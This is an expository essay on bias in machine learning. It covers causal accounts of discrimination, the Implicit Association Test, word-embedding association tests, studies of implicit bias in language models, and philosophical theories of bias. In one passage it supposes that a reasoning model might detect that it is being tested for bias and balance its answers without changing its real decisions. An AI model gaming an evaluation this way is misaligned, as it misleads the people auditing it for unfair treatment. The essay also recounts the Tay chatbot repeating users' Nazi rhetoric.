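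Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that such questions make sense as researchers pose them. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it vanished within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl diagrams the case with one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. The first arrow represents discrimination by the admissions staff, and researchers can isolate it by holding the department fixed.

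This method assumes modularity, which means that someone could change one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex, and compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass is part of being Catholic, not a separate effect of it. If all Catholics started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and we would have no reason to expect being Catholic to have the same effects.

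They think sex, as a social status, also consists partly of patterns like the expectation that men study mathematics. In a world where equally many women and men applied to mathematics departments, being a woman would mean something different. How a department would treat women in that world might not show whether it discriminates in this one.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and perhaps wrong, but it isn't like sex discrimination, because earlobes have no bearing on how society treats people. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would be more serious. They therefore argue that the social patterns Pearl's diagram treats as separate effects of sex are what make sex discrimination a distinctive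 wrong.

Defenders of causal methods can cite experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's, in which employers received CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Weinberger argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many such experiments change a signal of race, not race itself, so nobody has to imagine the same person with a different race. Other researchers define the effect of race as the effect of an employer's perception of it, a definition that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) challenge.

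Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is socially constructed but argue that it can still be a cause. They compare race with colour. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson and also because the object is red. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without changing its shade, but this doesn't stop redness from causing the peck. Likewise, race can cause a rejection even though nobody can change a person's race without changing some of the social facts that constitute it.

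This is a good reply to the claim that causal models can't represent race at all. But the models still aren't neutral because, as Mossé and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have to decide which facts constitute race and which comparison matters morally. A researcher who counts schooling as part of race may find discrimination where one who treats it as a separate qualification finds none.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is most serious for the just-world standard, because race might mean something very different in a world without racial injustice, or might not exist as a social category. Hellman's argument depends on a smaller causal claim, such as that redlining reduced a particular family's wealth. Specific lenders redlined specific neighbourhoods, so economists can try to estimate the effects without first working out what race would be in a just society.

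## What association tests find in text and language models

Ordinary text can carry the stereotypes of the people who wrote it, even though it has no column for race or sex and no labels to audit. Researchers look for these stereotypes with association tests, which measure how strongly a group is linked with a trait. The method began as a psychological test of people, and computer scientists adapted it to statistics about word use and later to the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

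### The Implicit Association Test in people

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. A participant sorts words as quickly as possible using two computer keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. If someone averages 700 milliseconds per word in the first round and 850 in the second, psychologists take the delay as a sign that the person associates pleasantness more closely with flowers than with insects. To measure a racial association, they replace the flowers and insects with names common among white and Black Americans.

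Researchers disagree about what the delay shows about a person. In the traditional interpretation, it reveals unconscious attitudes that people can't or won't express. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a newer view, in which the delay reflects associations people pick up from things that often occur together around them, regardless of what they believe. Scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report.

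Within a session, the parts of the test usually give consistent results, but scores are less stable over time. *Implicit and explicit attitudes toward gay men and lesbian women* reports an internal consistency of at least 0.92, where 1 is perfect. *Psychometric Properties of Two Implicit Associations Tests measuring Adult Attachment* examined two versions about close relationships, not social groups. When people repeated the test, their old and new scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.72 for one version but at most 0.27 for the other. At 0.27, the first score accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the second. An unstable score is a poor basis for judging an individual, though an average over many people can still be informative.

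Evidence that the IAT predicts behaviour is mixed. Oswald and colleagues reviewed how well it predicts ethnic and racial discrimination, and described the effects in the title of their 2015 paper as small and "of unknown societal significance". Lin and Li (2025) write in their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* that implicit bias influences behaviour more than explicit bias does, which is a stronger claim than the mixed findings support.

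### The word-embedding test

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), used the similarity between vectors as a counterpart to response time in association tests on people. They used 300-number vectors produced by GloVe, a widely used embedding method, from a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words).

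The Word Embedding Association Test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, with two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, it calculates:

s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The effect size is then:

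d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / [standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y]

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "love" at (1, 0) as the only pleasant word and "filth" at (0, 1) as the only unpleasant one.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "love" | Cosine with "filth" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| tulip | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
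| flea | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| wasp | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The flowers average 0.44 and the insects −0.44, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.50, so d is about 1.76, out of a maximum of 2.

The effect size, d, measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. If both flowers had an s of 0.01 and both insects had an s of −0.01, d would be 2, even though the differences were tiny.

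Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published IAT studies and reproduced every association they tested. The table shows three of these associations, with the original results from people.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White American names with pleasant words, Black American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
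| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

The researchers warn against comparing the two effect sizes directly, because the IAT's reflects variation among people, while the one in the last column reflects variation among words. Its larger numbers therefore don't mean that the text is more biased than people are.

They also found a correlation of 0.90 between how closely an occupation's vector matched female words and the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. Some of what the vectors encode is therefore accurate information about an unequal labour market. The association test alone can't distinguish an accurate record of who does which job from an exaggerated stereotype.

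The score measures a property of the trained vectors that is close to, but not the same as, word co-occurrence. Earlier pilot studies found much weaker associations in raw co-occurrence counts, because embedding methods amplify the patterns in the text. The link to the training data is still strong. GloVe calculates its vectors from those counts, and the researchers got similar results from a different embedding method trained on Google News.

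There was much less evidence about decisions. The researchers tested names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's CV experiment and found that the white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words, but they had to assume that pleasantness corresponded to an interview invitation. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives a more direct example of possible harm. A simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words would give a review a lower score if a Black-sounding name replaced a white-sounding one.

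Later researchers criticised the measure on several grounds:

- *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) objects that studies often use short word lists and no neutral words for comparison.
- *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size need not be more statistically significant than a small one.
- *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the score mixes explicit and implicit bias. An openly sexist essay and an unthinking turn of phrase can both move the same vectors.

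The test is now mostly of historical interest for auditing chatbots. GloVe gives a word one vector wherever it appears, but modern language models calculate a new one for each context. Companies often keep these vectors private, leaving outsiders only the model's answers to examine.

### Models that pass explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* with tests that GPT-4 passed. One was the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which asks questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two people didn't work hard enough to keep a job. When the text gave too little information to decide, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

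The researchers then gave eight models a word-association task. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four models based on Meta's Llama. The main round of testing took place between March and May 2024. A typical prompt listed words such as "wedding" and "salary" and told the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

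An answer's score is the share of one name's words that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the other name, minus 1. A score of 0 means no association, 1 means a perfectly stereotyped answer and −1 means the reverse. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose "girl" or "boy" for each of 14 school subjects. It assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two humanities subjects to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", for a score of 1.

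On average, the models' answers were significantly stereotyped. Bai and colleagues report biases for 19 of the 21 topics, though not all were in the expected direction. Apsel and Jones count 15 that were. The larger models tended to score higher.

These scores measure how a model responds to a prompt that requires it to pick one of two names for every word, which gives a model that has learned a stereotype an easy pattern to follow. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the scores with human IAT scores, because their task has no response times. By "implicit" they mean that the measurement is indirect, and they make no claim about whether a model is conscious of anything.

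Other researchers have since used the test on different groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked models directly, but on the association test the models in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender". But direct questions don't always produce less biased answers. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), which applies the test to a Dutch street language, cites earlier evidence that models give more biased answers when a prompt names the language variety and the trait.

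### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues also looked for a link between these associations and the models' decisions. In one scenario, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across the eight models, decisions disadvantaged the stereotyped groups more often than chance, but the effect was weaker and more variable than in the word task.

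The researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt to connect the two results. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If a model with a score of 0 had a 50 percent chance of making such a decision, a score of 1 would raise the chance to about 73 percent.

The analysis shows that associations and decisions are correlated, but the design makes a correlation likely. Both tasks used the same groups and traits, and GPT-4's prompt included its own word list when it made the decision. A model that had just written "Julia" after "wedding" may simply have kept its decision consistent with that pairing. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between the tasks may make them less realistic.

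The format of the question also mattered. GPT-4's decisions were less biased, though not perfectly unbiased, when it was asked about one person at a time and answered yes or no. Törnberg's annotation experiment also showed models one person at a time, and the effects of names were mostly small. A high association score is therefore weak evidence about how a model will rate a single applicant. It may be more relevant when an employer asks a model to divide candidates between two jobs.

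Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a statistics blog post about an early version of the study, argues that the findings shouldn't be surprising. A model learns an enormous number of associations from text, and developers then train it to avoid some of them in certain kinds of conversation. Someone who tries prompts outside that range will probably find one that brings a stereotype back. People also wouldn't want to remove every association, since some are useful facts about history or how people live. She suggests asking how often a task occurs in practice and whether the model does it worse than people would. This is a good criticism of treating one score as a model's overall level of bias, but it isn't a reason to dismiss a stereotyped recommendation in a task for which employers really use models.

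### Whether reasoning reduces the associations

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones tested whether this changes the results, using the 15 stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. They ran each test 50 times with and without reasoning. They switched a reasoning setting on or off in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for Llama 3.3 70B they added an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's models had no such switch, so Apsel and Jones compared GPT-4.1 with o3, a separate model with built-in reasoning.

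| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning was associated with a drop of about 70 percent for GPT and Claude and almost no change for the other two. The Claude result is better evidence, because GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in many ways besides reasoning. The drop was largest for associations between race and guilt and negligible for skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people.

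Reasoning does not seem to weaken all learned associations. Apsel and Jones tested words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative ones. People "restore" peace and health, for example, but "cause" damage and chaos. Reasoning did not significantly change how any of the models paired such words with positive and negative ones. Apsel and Jones therefore suspect that reasoning helps some models apply what their developers taught them about social stereotypes. They could not observe the models' internal workings, so this remains a hypothesis.

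The lower scores might also be specific to the test. A model that reasons about a list of names and stereotyped words may detect that the exercise tests for bias and balance its answers, without ranking job applicants any differently. The experiment included no decision task that could settle this.

### Hints about identity in place of names

Names are a crude signal of identity because they convey little about age or wealth, and one name can suggest a sex, a religion and a region at once. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from BBQ and an Indian version of it so that a characteristic hints at each person's group. One question describes a Person A with wrinkles and a Person B with smooth skin, instead of an old man and a younger one. It then recounts a conversation between them and asks who has trouble remembering things. The correct answer is "unknown"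 unless the text gives further evidence.

The researchers collected 140 possible hints from a database of everyday associations and asked 110 people which group, if any, each one brought to mind. They kept the 60 that people substantially agreed on. These hints cover age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status. Race is missing because people didn't agree enough on any of the hints for it.

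The bias score for ambiguous questions is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that reverse the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" to 30 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 49 and reverses it in 21, its score is 0.28. The table compares questions that state people's groups with questions that only imply them. Open-weight models are models anyone can download.

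| | Correct when stated | Correct when hinted | Bias when stated | Bias when hinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open-weight models | 87 percent | 27 percent | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98 percent | 68 percent | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97 percent | 76 percent | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89 percent | 42 percent | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All the models guessed more often when the questions only hinted at identity, but frequent guessing didn't always mean strong stereotyping. GPT-5-mini guessed on more than half of these questions, yet its guesses leaned only slightly towards the stereotype. The open-weight models' guesses followed the stereotype more than twice as often as they reversed it. When the researchers replaced the hints with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, these models answered at least 93 percent of the ambiguous questions correctly, so the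 format alone can't explain the result.

Caste had the highest average bias among the open-weight models, at 0.60. Vedula and colleagues report that gender had the lowest, but their other figures contradict this. Three of the eight models scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on gender. Even if the other five had scored zero, the gender average would have been about 0.13, higher than the 0.11 they give for religion.

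Prompts with five worked examples and an instruction to be fair cut the open-weight models' average bias from 0.31 to 0.06, though caste bias was still 0.23. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average to 0.13. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.39 to 0.18, whereas Apsel and Jones found that a similar instruction made no difference to this model's word associations. The two tests evidently measure different behaviours, though both sets of researchers call the result implicit bias.

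ImplicitBBQ measures answers to short, artificial questions. The researchers tested the three closed models on only 600 examples, and they didn't compare any model's score with its decisions in hiring, lending or medicine.

### How far the scores reflect the training data

Language models plausibly learn many of these associations from text. The patterns exist in how people use language online. Johnson cites an analysis of Google searches in which people were two and a half times more likely to ask whether their son was gifted than whether their daughter was. But when a model's answers resemble a social stereotype, the resemblance doesn't show which data produced the answers or whether later training strengthened them.

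Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word choices with associations in two of OpenAI's embedding models. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. This suggests that the word choices and the embeddings share some patterns, but the researchers had no access to GPT-4's own embeddings and could not be sure that the models were trained on the same data.

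Developers also change a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, often by training it on people's choices between two answers. Bai and colleagues suggest that these comparisons might have amplified bias in decisions between two people. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can also develop new biases as they explore, so a biased choice need not reflect a bias in the training data.

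Tracing a bias to particular texts is more practical with word embeddings than with language models, and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) develops a method for it. The most direct test for a language model would be to change the relevant text, retrain the model and see whether its score changes. None of the three studies of language models did this, so their scores are evidence of how the models behave but don't measure the training datasets.

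## Whether "implicit bias" describes a dataset

Psychologists first used the term "implicit bias" for people, and researchers who run association tests on language models have borrowed it. In discussions of machine learning, it can refer to any of three claims:

- People with implicit biases made the data.
- The data contain an implicit bias.
- A model trained on the data has an implicit bias.

Each claim can be true without the others. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, 16 hours after its launch because it was endorsing Nazi ideology and harassing people in ways it had learned from users. Johnson gives Tay as an example of algorithmic bias, but those users' bias was explicit. Clerks with implicit biases may enter every date of birth correctly and leave no trace of their biases in the files. A model can also treat groups unequally when nothing is wrong with its data, as in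 the k-means demonstration by Ghadiri and colleagues.

An implicit bias in people can become an explicit one in software. An inquiry in 1988 found that a program for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. The program's author had carefully analysed how the staff chose applicants. The staff may not have been aware of these preferences, but if the author wrote them down as rules, the program's bias was explicit.

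Optimisation theorists, who study how training procedures reach their solutions, use "implicit bias" in an unrelated sense, for a procedure's tendency to reach one particular set of weights when many often fit the data equally well, even though nobody specified which one. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and fits its data perfectly whenever a + 2b = 5. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all work. Gradient descent, the standard method of changing weights in small steps to reduce the error, will end at (1, 2) if both weights start at zero. Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares. This kind of bias is a property of the training procedure and need not have anything to do with social groups.

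### Three accounts from psychology

In the traditional account, an implicit bias is an attitude or stereotype that people don't know they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but might still distrust feedback from women at work. Philosophers disagree about what such a bias is. Yang's *The Landscape of Bias* lists several proposals, including an unconscious belief, an automatic reaction that can contradict a person's beliefs, and a mental image.

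Implicit bias is a state of mind, so a dataset can't have it. A dataset can contain the results of somebody's attitude, such as harsh labels. An engineer who suspects this should look at how the labelers worked, because the attitude itself is not in the data.

Other psychologists think of implicit bias as an automatic association. Nanay, who prefers to explain bias by mental images, describes this view in *Implicit bias as mental imagery*. Someone who has seen more female than male caregivers may come to associate caregivers with women, so that thinking of a caregiver brings a woman to mind. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, concludes that implicit bias does seem to be associative but isn't necessarily unreflective.

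A dataset comes closer to meeting this condition, because it can contain more mentions of caregivers together with women than with men. But a frequency is not an association in the psychological sense, since nothing in a file makes one word bring another to mind. Word vectors are a better candidate, because a program can use them to get from "caregiver" to "woman" and an engineer can alter them.

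A third account, which Nanay takes from the psychologist Jan De Houwer, treats bias as a feature of observable behaviour, whatever its cause. If a loan decision counts as behaviour, a lending model can be biased in this sense, but a dataset can't, because it doesn't respond to anyone. An engineer can apply this account by comparing how a model treats different groups, but the account doesn't explain where a difference comes from.

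Even in people, a biased test result may not be evidence of an unconscious bias. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick argue in *Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures* that if "implicit" means unconscious, researchers should not equate implicit bias with bias on implicit measures such as the Implicit Association Test. They report that the psychologists who commented on their work overwhelmingly agreed. An association test on word vectors is therefore even weaker evidence of anything like an unconscious attitude in the training text.

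### Johnson's nearest-neighbour classifier

Johnson argues that a bias can be implicit in a stronger sense, because no rule or belief states it anywhere. The main example is the program that predicts who is good with computers. It uses the k-nearest-neighbours method, which stores records of known cases and classifies a new case by a vote among the k records most similar to it. Suppose the program has records of these 11 people:

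| Age | 19 | 22 | 25 | 31 | 38 | 58 | 64 | 66 | 71 | 75 | 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good with computers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

If k is 5, the program finds the five people closest in age to the new person. For a 60-year-old, they are the people aged 58, 64, 66, 71 and 75. Four of the five are bad with computers, so the program predicts that the 60-year-old is too. It predicts "bad" for everyone aged 52 or over and "good" for everyone aged 50 or under. That includes a new 66-year-old, although the only 66-year-old on record is good with computers.

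The program behaves as if it had a rule that older people are bad with computers, but nobody wrote one. The code only subtracts ages, sorts the differences and counts votes. Johnson calls this kind of bias truly implicit.

Johnson then compares the program with two academics who each help an elderly colleague, Jan, to join a video call. One says they helped because Jan is elderly and elderly people are bad with computers. The other can't explain the decision to help, and says that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else. The second academic might have an unconscious belief about the elderly, or might work more like the nearest-neighbour program. Jan's age would then call up memories of similar people, most of whom struggled with computers. In the second case, the academic has no belief about elderly people in general, conscious or unconscious, that could explain the behaviour,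 so the bias would be truly implicit, like the program's.

This is an argument that people could have such biases, but it doesn't establish that anyone does. Yang mentions a 2001 experiment that fits the idea, in which pictures of admired Black people and disliked white people weakened participants' automatic preference for white people for some time. If people judge by remembered examples, new examples should have this effect. But the pictures could also have had this effect by weakening automatic associations that participants already had.

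The example is more convincing for models than for datasets. Johnson describes the dataset as reflecting a stereotype, but attributes the bias to the program's operation. If the programmer changes k from 5 to 11, all 11 people on record vote every time. The program then predicts, by six votes to five, that everybody is good with computers. This makes the program useless, but it no longer treats older people differently, even though the records are the same. The step from "old" to "bad with computers" therefore depends on both the data and the procedure.

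This is easy to miss because nearest-neighbour programs keep their records and consult them for every prediction, so the dataset makes up most of the model. A neural network doesn't need its training records once it has learned its weights. Stinson objects that Johnson considers only biased datasets and so avoids asking whether algorithms themselves can be biased. The choice of k is a small example of what focusing on datasets leaves out.

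### Bias as a way to handle incomplete evidence

Johnson's comparison depends on a neutral notion of bias, which *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) calls the functional account. The account starts from the fact that evidence often fits several conclusions. For example, the image on the retina is flat, so the same shading could come from a bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below or a flat drawing. People usually see a bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption works well on land, although it can make a flat drawing look raised. Deep-sea creatures that lived with light from below would do better with the opposite assumption.

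Johnson calls this assumption a bias even when it leads to the right answer. On the functional account, a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. A social bias does this in a way that mimics reasoning from the belief that someone belongs to a group to the conclusion that the person has the group's stereotypical traits.

Very different mechanisms can produce the same social bias. Johnson imagines a woman, Mary, applying to three graduate programmes in mathematics. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. The second professes equality, but feels that Mary just seems less suitable. The third is a computer program trained on records of successful students, most of them men. All three rate Mary as unsuitable because she is a woman, so they have the same bias in the functional sense, although only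 the first could state it.

Johnson also borrows an example from chess. Players can choose every move consciously and still be surprised when an opponent complains that they always bring their queen out early. The habit is a pattern across their moves that they may never have thought of as a plan.

It is not enough for an engineer to search a program for a prejudiced rule. Even if the engineer removes one, another mechanism, such as the use of proxies, may have the same effect. Johnson divides remedies into internal ones, such as changing the training data or blocking an inference, and external ones, which change the social patterns that the data record. Internal remedies are usually easier but often short-lived, and Johnson expects a complete solution to need both. This advice is reasonable, but an engineer following it would still have to work out which records to change.

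### Objections to the analogy

Neither a dataset nor a nearest-neighbour program is aware of anything or dislikes anyone. Johnson accepts that these differences from people might matter. A theory of responsibility could justify treating people's biases as entirely distinct from a program's. Psychologists might also discover that human bias necessarily involves feelings, which software may lack. Johnson claims only that the two kinds of bias can have a similar structure, and a lack of awareness doesn't refute that.

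Similar results can also come from different processes. Johnson and Gabriel Dupre warn that a program and a judge may both rate a defendant as likely to reoffend but arrive at that rating differently. A remedy that works on judges, such as asking them to reconsider their assumptions, may therefore have no counterpart for the program.

A more serious problem is that the functional notion of bias covers all learning from examples, so saying that a model has such a bias amounts to saying that it can generalise. Johnson's paper first uses the nearest-neighbour method to tell skis from snowboards by their length and width, and that program is biased in this sense too. So is gradient descent when it converges to (1, 2).

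Johnson intends this breadth. If every bias were a fault, a perfectly objective reasoner would have none and could never draw a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. This is a good reason for philosophers to study bias in general. But as Johnson recognises, separating the harmful biases from the useful ones requires a further theory, and an engineer needs that theory before deciding what to change.

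The analogy also hides why the data are skewed. Johnson describes three ways in which the records about age and computers could have come about:

- The programmer collected them at a library on a day when high-school students were teaching social media to residents of an assisted living facility. The sample therefore had too many skilled young people and too many older people who needed help.
- The person who labelled the records was prejudiced and marked capable older people as bad with computers.
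- The records are accurate, and older people really are worse with computers on average.

The program would do the same arithmetic in all three cases, and its bias would be equally implicit. But a better sample would help only with the library data, and a skills test would correct only the prejudiced labels. The term "truly implicit" describes how the program uses its records, so an engineer can't use it to choose between these remedies.

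Yang instead objects that human bias varies much more than a trained model's. Yang cites a review in which people's scores on two sessions of the IAT correlated at only about 0.5. In another study, participants made to feel anger or disgust showed more bias against a fictitious group than participants in a neutral mood. A nearest-neighbour program always gives the same answer for the same records and input. Since anger adds no new records, Yang argues that something outside Johnson's model must change how people use the memories they already have.

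The objection makes it unlikely that the nearest-neighbour method fully explains human bias. It is less of a problem for the idea of truly implicit bias, because a process that varies with mood could still work without a stated rule. The contrast between people and models is also weaker for chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. A dataset doesn't change with anyone's mood, and in this respect it resembles a biased person even less than a model does.

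### Kelly's account of bias as departure from a norm

Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, much as Fazelpour and Danks do. The definition covers things without minds. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a biased coin, which departs from the standard set by fair coins because it isn't equally likely to land heads or tails. "Biased" is usually a criticism when applied to a referee, but not when applied to a coin.

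Kelly's account suits datasets better than Johnson's functional account. In Johnson's sense, a bias takes a system from evidence to a conclusion, and a dataset doesn't draw conclusions. But a dataset can depart from a standard, which is what Kelly means by bias. If it lists Jan and many other older people as bad with computers when they are good with them, it is biased in Kelly's sense before anyone trains a model on it.

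On this account, an engineer must also name the standard, as with the bank's loan files. Doing so identifies sampling as the source of the skew in the library data, and labelling as the source in the prejudiced labels.

Johnson thinks a strength of Kelly's account is that it can explain why people disagree about what is biased. People tend to judge themselves and others by their own norms, so they find bias more easily in others.

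Yang uses Kelly's definition to distinguish between departures from truth and departures from fairness. A risk tool that overestimates every defendant's risk by the same amount departs from truth but treats groups alike. A tool that overestimates one group's risk and underestimates another's may be accurate on average across all defendants but still unfair.

Johnson doubts that the definition captures every bias, or only biases. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm, but we wouldn't normally call this a bias. Vision scientists call the visual system's assumption about light a bias, even though it usually gives the right answer. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that many typical cases of bias don't involve evidence that fits several conclusions. For instance, people can ignore evidence against a favourite theory even when that evidence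 settles the matter. Johnson suggests that such habits might have evolved from abilities for dealing with real uncertainty, but admits that this is hard to establish.

Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the word "bias" has no harmless sense. If Berker is right, statisticians misuse the word when they call a coin biased, and anyone who calls a dataset biased is criticising it. An engineer would still need to know which standard the data fail to meet.

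Kelly's definition doesn't explain the word "implicit". The word adds little when the dataset is a table, because records of ages or loans contain no stated generalisations, so any bias in them is implicit. It is more useful for text. A collection of web pages can include sentences claiming that women are bad at mathematics, and words for men can also appear near mathematical words more often than words for women do. A filter might remove the sentences but leave the pattern. An engineer who distinguishes explicit from implicit bias in this sense will know that the filter isn't enough, without assuming anything about what the writers were thinking.

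### The bias of crowds

Some psychologists locate implicit bias in social settings instead of individual minds, which makes the comparison with data more promising. Keith Payne and two colleagues proposed this in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017). In their model, a person's surroundings make certain associations come to mind more easily. A Confederate monument on the way to class might do this. The effect on any one person fluctuates, but the average over many people is stable.

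*Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) describes evidence from students on 18 college campuses who took an implicit test of racial bias twice. Individual students' two scores correlated at only 0.25, but the campus averages correlated at 0.72. When the researchers shuffled the students into random groups, the correlation between group averages fell to about the level for individuals, so averaging alone can't explain why the campus averages were so stable.

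Even a small difference between places can produce stable averages. Suppose that 2 percent of the variation in scores comes from where people live and the other 98 percent is chance. If people take the test twice, their two scores will correlate at 0.02. Averaging the scores of 100 people in each place divides the chance variation by 100, from 98 to 0.98. The place averages from the two tests will correlate at 2/(2 + 0.98), or about 0.67.

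Connor and Evers (2020) argue in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that implicit bias is a property of individuals, and that the tests measure it with a lot of error. Averaging cancels much of the error, and places differ because people with more bias cluster in some of them. To challenge Payne's model, they showed that average scores for each day of the week are even more stable, with a correlation of 0.95, although the day accounts for only about 0.01 percent of the variation in individual scores. They argue that this stability is not a good reason to conclude that implicit bias is mainly a property of weekdays.

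Payne and colleagues reply that Connor and Evers have restated the bias-of-crowds model, since both sides agree that people and settings vary and that averaging reduces error. They also think a tiny difference between weekdays could matter if it predicted discrimination across millions of people. Their reply is fair on the statistics, but it doesn't settle why campuses differ. Monuments and other surroundings might affect everyone on a campus, or some campuses might attract more biased students, and the shuffling test can't distinguish between these explanations. Following students who change campuses would be more informative.

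There is also some historical evidence that places have lasting effects on implicit bias. Average implicit bias tends to be higher today where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860. In slides for the National Academies, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, Payne reports a correlation of 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Present-day inequalities, such as segregation and differences in poverty, statistically account for part of the link. These are correlations, so they don't prove that inequality causes the bias.

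Payne's model, designed for test scores, also suits datasets that combine many people's judgements. Suppose a platform has 100 annotators, who each label ten harmless posts in African American English and ten in standard English. Each annotator has a 10 percent chance of wrongly marking a post in African American English as offensive, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly marking one in standard English. The dataset will contain about 100 wrong labels for African American English and 50 for standard English. On average, an annotator will make one mistake on the first set of posts and half a mistake on the second, which is too little evidence to call anyone prejudiced.

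Replacing the annotators with others who have the same error rates wouldn't help, because the totals would stay about the same. The platform would have to change something all the annotators share, such as the instructions or the lack of context around each post. Payne similarly recommends changing situations in society instead of people.

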